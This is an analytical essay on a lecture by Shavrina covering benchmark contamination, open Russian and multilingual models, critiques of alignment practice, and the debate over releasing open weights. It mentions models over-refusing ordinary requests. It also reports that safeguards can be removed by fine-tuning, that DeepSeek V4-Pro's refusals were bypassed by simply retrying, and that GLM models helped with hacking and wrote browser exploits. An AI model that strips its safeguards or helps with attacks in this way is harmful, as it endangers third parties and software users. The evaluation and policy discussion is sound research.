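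If s is above zero more consistently than chance would explain, the file was probably in the model's training data. To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text to which they had added ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further trial, it began to work reliably when a test set appeared about four times.

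Shavrina describes this as a difference in how well the model solves the problems. The method compares the probability of the text, so it can show that a model saw a test but not that it answers from memory. She then says that ARC, a set of school science questions, was "definitely" in the training data of the model Mistral and appeared there at least ten times. Oren and colleagues tested five existing models on eight benchmarks and found "little evidence for pervasive contamination". Their most suspicious result was the easier part of ARC on Mistral, with a p-value of 0.001. In almost 40 comparisons, a value that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and they warn against treating it as proof. Their test also can't show that a model is uncontaminated, because it misses single copies and paraphrases.

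In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to restore it. In one question, the model had to choose which of four options is not a non-state actor that threatens the United States. The right answer is China, and ChatGPT correctly filled in a hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers". Even a model that knew the subject thoroughly could not work out which wrong answers an examiner had chosen. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, ChatGPT restored the exact wording 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the test raised its rate to nearly 100%.

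Shavrina's conclusion that MMLU had leaked to these two models is reasonable, though Deng and colleagues say only that it "could potentially" have done so, and they consider the method less reliable than searching the training data. The evidence is weaker for her claim that TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, leaked to Mistral. Mistral guessed 15% of the missing options exactly, compared with 12% for ChatGPT. Its guesses did overlap heavily with the originals, scoring 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) treats any overlap above 0.4 as a sign of leakage, but by that standard TruthfulQA had also leaked to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which scored 0.46 and 0.43.

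Google's PaLM could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it to. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found that 1.4% of the passages in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. These translated passages contained more than 30 million sentence pairs in 44 languages. Shavrina reports both percentages correctly and adds that translation deteriorates significantly when the model is retrained without the examples.

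But Briakou and colleagues trained only small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, rather than retraining the full model, which has 540 billion. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. For translation into English from widely used languages, with no solved examples in the prompt, removing the sentence pairs from the training data cut the 1-billion model's score from 12.5 to 5.1, but the 8-billion model's only from 24.0 to 22.2. The study therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one in the lecture, since the effect shrinks with size and nobody measured it at PaLM's own scale. It still supports Shavrina on the first definition of emergence, because PaLM had seen millions of translations, so its skill did not appear without relevant training. This is not test leakage, however, because a model that learns to translate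 from example translations has learned the skill being tested.

### How much leakage raises scores

Finding test items in the training data doesn't show how much they changed a model's score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of test items had leaked, depending on the benchmark. Models were generally much more accurate on the leaked items in ARC and HellaSwag, but leakage made little difference on MMLU. The most striking masked-answer result was also on MMLU, so leakage may have done little harm there.

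Later work suggests the problem is more serious. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that several benchmarks, including MMLU, had leaked substantially into both training collections it examined, and that larger Llama models usually gained more from the leakage than smaller ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites similar evidence from translation, as well as experiments in which altered copies of test questions helped models almost as much as unaltered ones. If large models make better use of leaked answers, a skill that appears only in large models may partly be better recall, which complicates defining emergence by size.

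One remedy is to write new questions. *MMLU-CF* (2024) did this for MMLU, and scores were well below the 88.0% that a leading model had reached on the original. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the best open models tested, scored 71.6%. The new questions may be harder, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to leakage. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the masked-answer test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored hidden options much more often on public benchmarks than on freshly generated ones. Shavrina's warning about public tests therefore still applies to models released two years after her lecture.

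It applies much less to problems whose answers nobody knew. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. This lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar holds in a separable Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. There, the question is whether every bounded linear operator maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that the answer is no, which gives an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*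 (2026) rebuilt the computer-readable version, which passed three separate proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces and not only the wider class of Banach spaces, where counterexamples already existed.

Claude may well have learned from those earlier counterexamples, as a mathematician would, but it can't have copied an answer that did not exist. Memorising tests therefore no longer fully explains what language models can do. The ability may still not be emergent. Developers train models on mathematics deliberately, so the ability doesn't meet the first definition. It would meet the definition based on size only if someone showed that smaller versions of the same model lack it.

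## Open models, alignment and the risks of AI

Shavrina argues for openness in the last part of her evaluation lecture because she doubts published scores, and leaked tests are hard to find in closed training data. By then, teams she led had already released two families of language models for free.

### ruGPT-3, mGPT and BLOOM

ruGPT-3 applies the design of OpenAI's GPT-3 to Russian on a much smaller scale. Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues (2023), in *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, describe versions with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters. Shavrina is one of the paper's thirteen authors. The team trained the models on 450 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news sites, books and the web, including parts of her Taiga corpus. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them. On Russian SuperGLUE, without fine-tuning or solved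 examples, the largest version scored 50.5 out of 100, against 81.1 for people. FRED-T5-XL, a later model from the same group, reached 75.2 after fine-tuning on the tasks.

Zmitrovich and colleagues warn that the web text contains stereotypes, but they did not measure the effect on the models because they lacked peer-reviewed tests for it. They ask developers to run their own safety checks before deploying the models. They also object to the use of their work for censorship, disinformation or dehumanising content, though the MIT licence does not prohibit these uses.

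In *mGPT* (2022), Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, again including Shavrina, extended the approach to 61 languages. The two models have 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, were trained on 600 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and the web, and are available under the MIT licence. About 20 of the languages, including Tuvan, Yakut and Buryat, are those of former Soviet republics or small peoples of Russia, and hardly any earlier model of this type had covered them.

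The smaller model did about as well as XGLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters and covers half as many languages. The larger one predicted text better but did not consistently do better on tests. Both models' knowledge varied by language. On questions with three possible answers, such as where Dante was born, they generally chose correctly at least 60% of the time in Germanic and Romance languages, but less than half the time in Slavic ones.

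mGPT's accuracy at recognising hate speech was close to chance. As in TAPE, the model's answer was the description, such as "hateful" or "normal", to which it assigned a higher probability. Without solved examples, the smaller model was right 50.0% of the time across five languages and the larger one 53.1%. Shliazhko and colleagues suggest that the training text may be biased, that the languages may interfere with one another, or that the test may be faulty. The test measured only recognition, so it is poor evidence of how often mGPT would produce hate speech. The researchers accept that people could use the models for propaganda in every language covered, and they hope that programs for detecting machine-written text will limit the damage.

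Shavrina had a smaller part in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists her among dozens of people who worked on evaluation and interpretability. Hundreds of researchers built the model on a French public supercomputer because only rich organisations could afford to train such models, and most of them kept the results private. The researchers also wrote an ethical charter that commits the project to diversity, openness and responsibility.

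BLOOM's corpus covers 46 human languages, not including Russian, and their shares are very unequal. According to Shavrina's lecture, English makes up 30.3% of the corpus and Chi Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, makes up 0.00002%. The corpus is 1.61 terabytes, so Chi Tumbuka's share is about 320 kilobytes, less text than many novels contain.

### Four complaints about alignment

In her lecture, Shavrina defines alignment as "methods and tools to align ML outputs with human values of any kind". In the usual method, people compare a model's replies and a second program learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the model to produce replies that this program rates highly. In some versions, another language model replaces the human judges.

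Her definition of alignment concerns a model's outputs. Many safety researchers instead use the word for the problem of whether a capable system is pursuing the goals its developers intended or only appears to be. The lecture doesn't go into that problem, although its reading list includes Yoshua Bengio's essay on how rogue AI may arise.

She then lists four problems with how companies practise alignment. These are her own claims, and the slides include no figures to support them.

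Shavrina complains of "undiversified value systems", in which few cultures are represented. This is likely when a model learns the preferences of whoever judges its replies. Adding languages does not solve the problem, because a model could write fluent Yakut and still reflect the opinions of raters in California. People within one culture also hold different values, as the disagreements over TAPE's ethics labels showed.

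**Models avoid whole topics.** A chemistry teacher who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may get a refusal instead of the correct answer. Shavrina thinks companies have replaced aligning values with limiting their own risks. She sums up their attitude as "no matter what happens", which is probably a literal translation of a Russian phrase meaning "I only hope nothing comes of it". A timid schoolteacher in Chekhov's "The Man in a Case" says it constantly. She is right that a refusal can protect the company at the user's expense, but it can also protect a third person, and the slides give no way to tell these cases apart.

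**Users can't change their own software.** Shavrina appeals to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share their programs. She describes the user's view as "this is my LLM, my program, I will change it the way I want". Stallman's principle allows changes the developer dislikes, so it must also allow users to remove a model's refusals.

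**Research needs an unaligned model.** She argues that to design good alignment, researchers have to start from a model that can follow instructions but has not yet had values trained into it. Otherwise they can't separate the effect of their own method from that of the company's, much as a drug trial is hard to interpret if every patient is already taking another drug. This is the most practical of the four complaints, though it establishes only that researchers need access to such a model, not that everyone does.

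### Three remedies and two kinds of licence

As remedies, Shavrina proposes data transparency, open models, code and licences, and more research on how models generalise, how safe they are and where they fail. She argues that alignment and emergent abilities both depend on what developers put into the training data. In her slides, she asks whether developers have unknowingly added something to the data, and how to make it representative and safe. With open data, outsiders can investigate these questions themselves.

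mGPT is some evidence that openness helps with the shortage of languages. After the first release, the team worked with other language researchers to collect more text and published 23 further versions of the smaller model, each for one language, including Bashkir, Chuvash and Tuvan. The extra text improved the models' predictions. This shows better command of those languages, however, and not better alignment with their speakers' values.

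Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. He puts the Chinese families DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in the first group, and OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit laboratories, in the second. A downloaded GLM model lets Shavrina change her own software, as she wishes, but does much less for data transparency because its training text is private.

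Shavrina names MIT and Apache 2.0 as the main open-source licences and calls GPL v2 "also good". MIT requires users to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, and GPL v2 requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. None of them restricts what people use the software for.

Responsible AI Licences do. The one that Shavrina reproduces forbids thirteen kinds of use, including:

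- breaking the law or exploiting minors
- spreading false information in order to harm others
- publishing machine-written text without saying so
- making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- giving medical advice
- supporting law enforcement, immigration or asylum decisions, for example by predicting who will commit a crime.

BLOOM has a licence of this type, while her own teams' models have the MIT licence. She doesn't say which she prefers. Her complaint about software freedom fits MIT better, since a rural clinic that adapted a model under the stricter licence could not use it for medical advice, however well it worked. The licence's owner can also enforce these bans only against people it can identify and take to court, so someone who uses a downloaded copy on a private computer to harass a neighbour faces little risk.

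### Jobs, politics and weapons

In her slides on wider risks, Shavrina mostly reports other people's work. On jobs, she cites a 2023 OpenAI study, which estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%, with better-paid jobs potentially more exposed. These figures do not show whether the affected workers would become more productive, move to other tasks or lose their jobs, and Shavrina makes no forecast.

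On political bias, she introduces the "LLM political compass", named after a questionnaire that places people on left-right and authoritarian-libertarian scales. Researchers have given the questionnaire to language models. She links a 2024 paper on the subject but does not say which way models lean.

Shavrina discusses catastrophic risk in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and summarises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling such dangers. The plan calls for developers to track risk with tests, look for unforeseen dangers, and set minimum safety standards. She does not estimate the risk or say whether she thinks the plan is adequate.

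She describes the plan as "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a model, watches what happens and makes corrections. This is hard to reconcile with her remedies. A company can test an open-weight model before release as thoroughly as a closed one, but later corrections do not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

### The case against releasing weights

Critics of open release build on this point. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer who releases the weights permanently gives up these options, and further training can often remove the model's built-in safeguards. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI's researchers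 call the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. In mid-2026, AISI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models.

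The simulated network had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected real one, but AISI did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In October 2026, writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reported a similar result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

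The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI put it at four months on average in early 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated 93 days for the leading open-weight model on December 3. The estimates use different tests, so the difference between three and seven months may not mean that open models are especially weak at security.

Some open-weight models will help with dangerous tasks without any tampering. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. The developer chose this, since a company can train a model to refuse before publishing the weights. But AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by retrying a few times.

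*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that the danger extends to real software. In Lee's test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

### What defenders of openness reply

Shavrina gave her lecture before open models could do this, and she does not answer the objection there. Others who favour open models have answered it.

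Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws first. He says that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, and that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. He concedes that attackers can make open models more useful to themselves by removing the safety training. But unlike the critics, he concludes that because attackers have these tools anyway, defenders should get the best closed models and American companies should release more open ones.

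In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) tests the argument against events. In April 2026, Anthropic had warned that the abilities of its closed model Claude Mythos would be a serious security danger if they spread. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of harm. He wrote that even if Mythos had been open in April, things would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no collapse.

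In October, a wave of critical flaws was reported in widely used software. Lambert still largely defends his view but admits he is nervous, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. The wave does not clearly support either side. Companies can repair flaws once someone reports them, so a surge in reports is partly a sign of defenders at work. The number of reports also does not show whether the flaws were found with open or closed models. A month without disaster is a short time in which to judge a release that nobody can undo.

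Both replies assume that defenders can fix flaws in time. Closed models reach a given level of skill first, which gives defenders a few months to fix the flaws those models find before an open model can find them too. AISI also describes this gap as preparation time. This works for a browser, which its maker can update within days. It works much less well for the biological weapons in Shavrina's slides, because nobody can make a population immune that quickly. Evidence that the internet has coped so far is therefore a weak argument for releasing a model skilled in dangerous biology.

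Openness clearly helps some safety work. AISI notes that some research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights, and that users can run an open model without sending data to its maker. These benefits support Shavrina's complaint about the lack of unaligned models. But a company could meet that need by lending such a model to selected researchers, or by publishing one well below the state of the art, as ruGPT-3 now is. It could also let outsiders inspect its training data without releasing any weights. None of these compromises would satisfy her demand for software freedom, which belongs to every user and includes the right to make changes that the developer considers unsafe.
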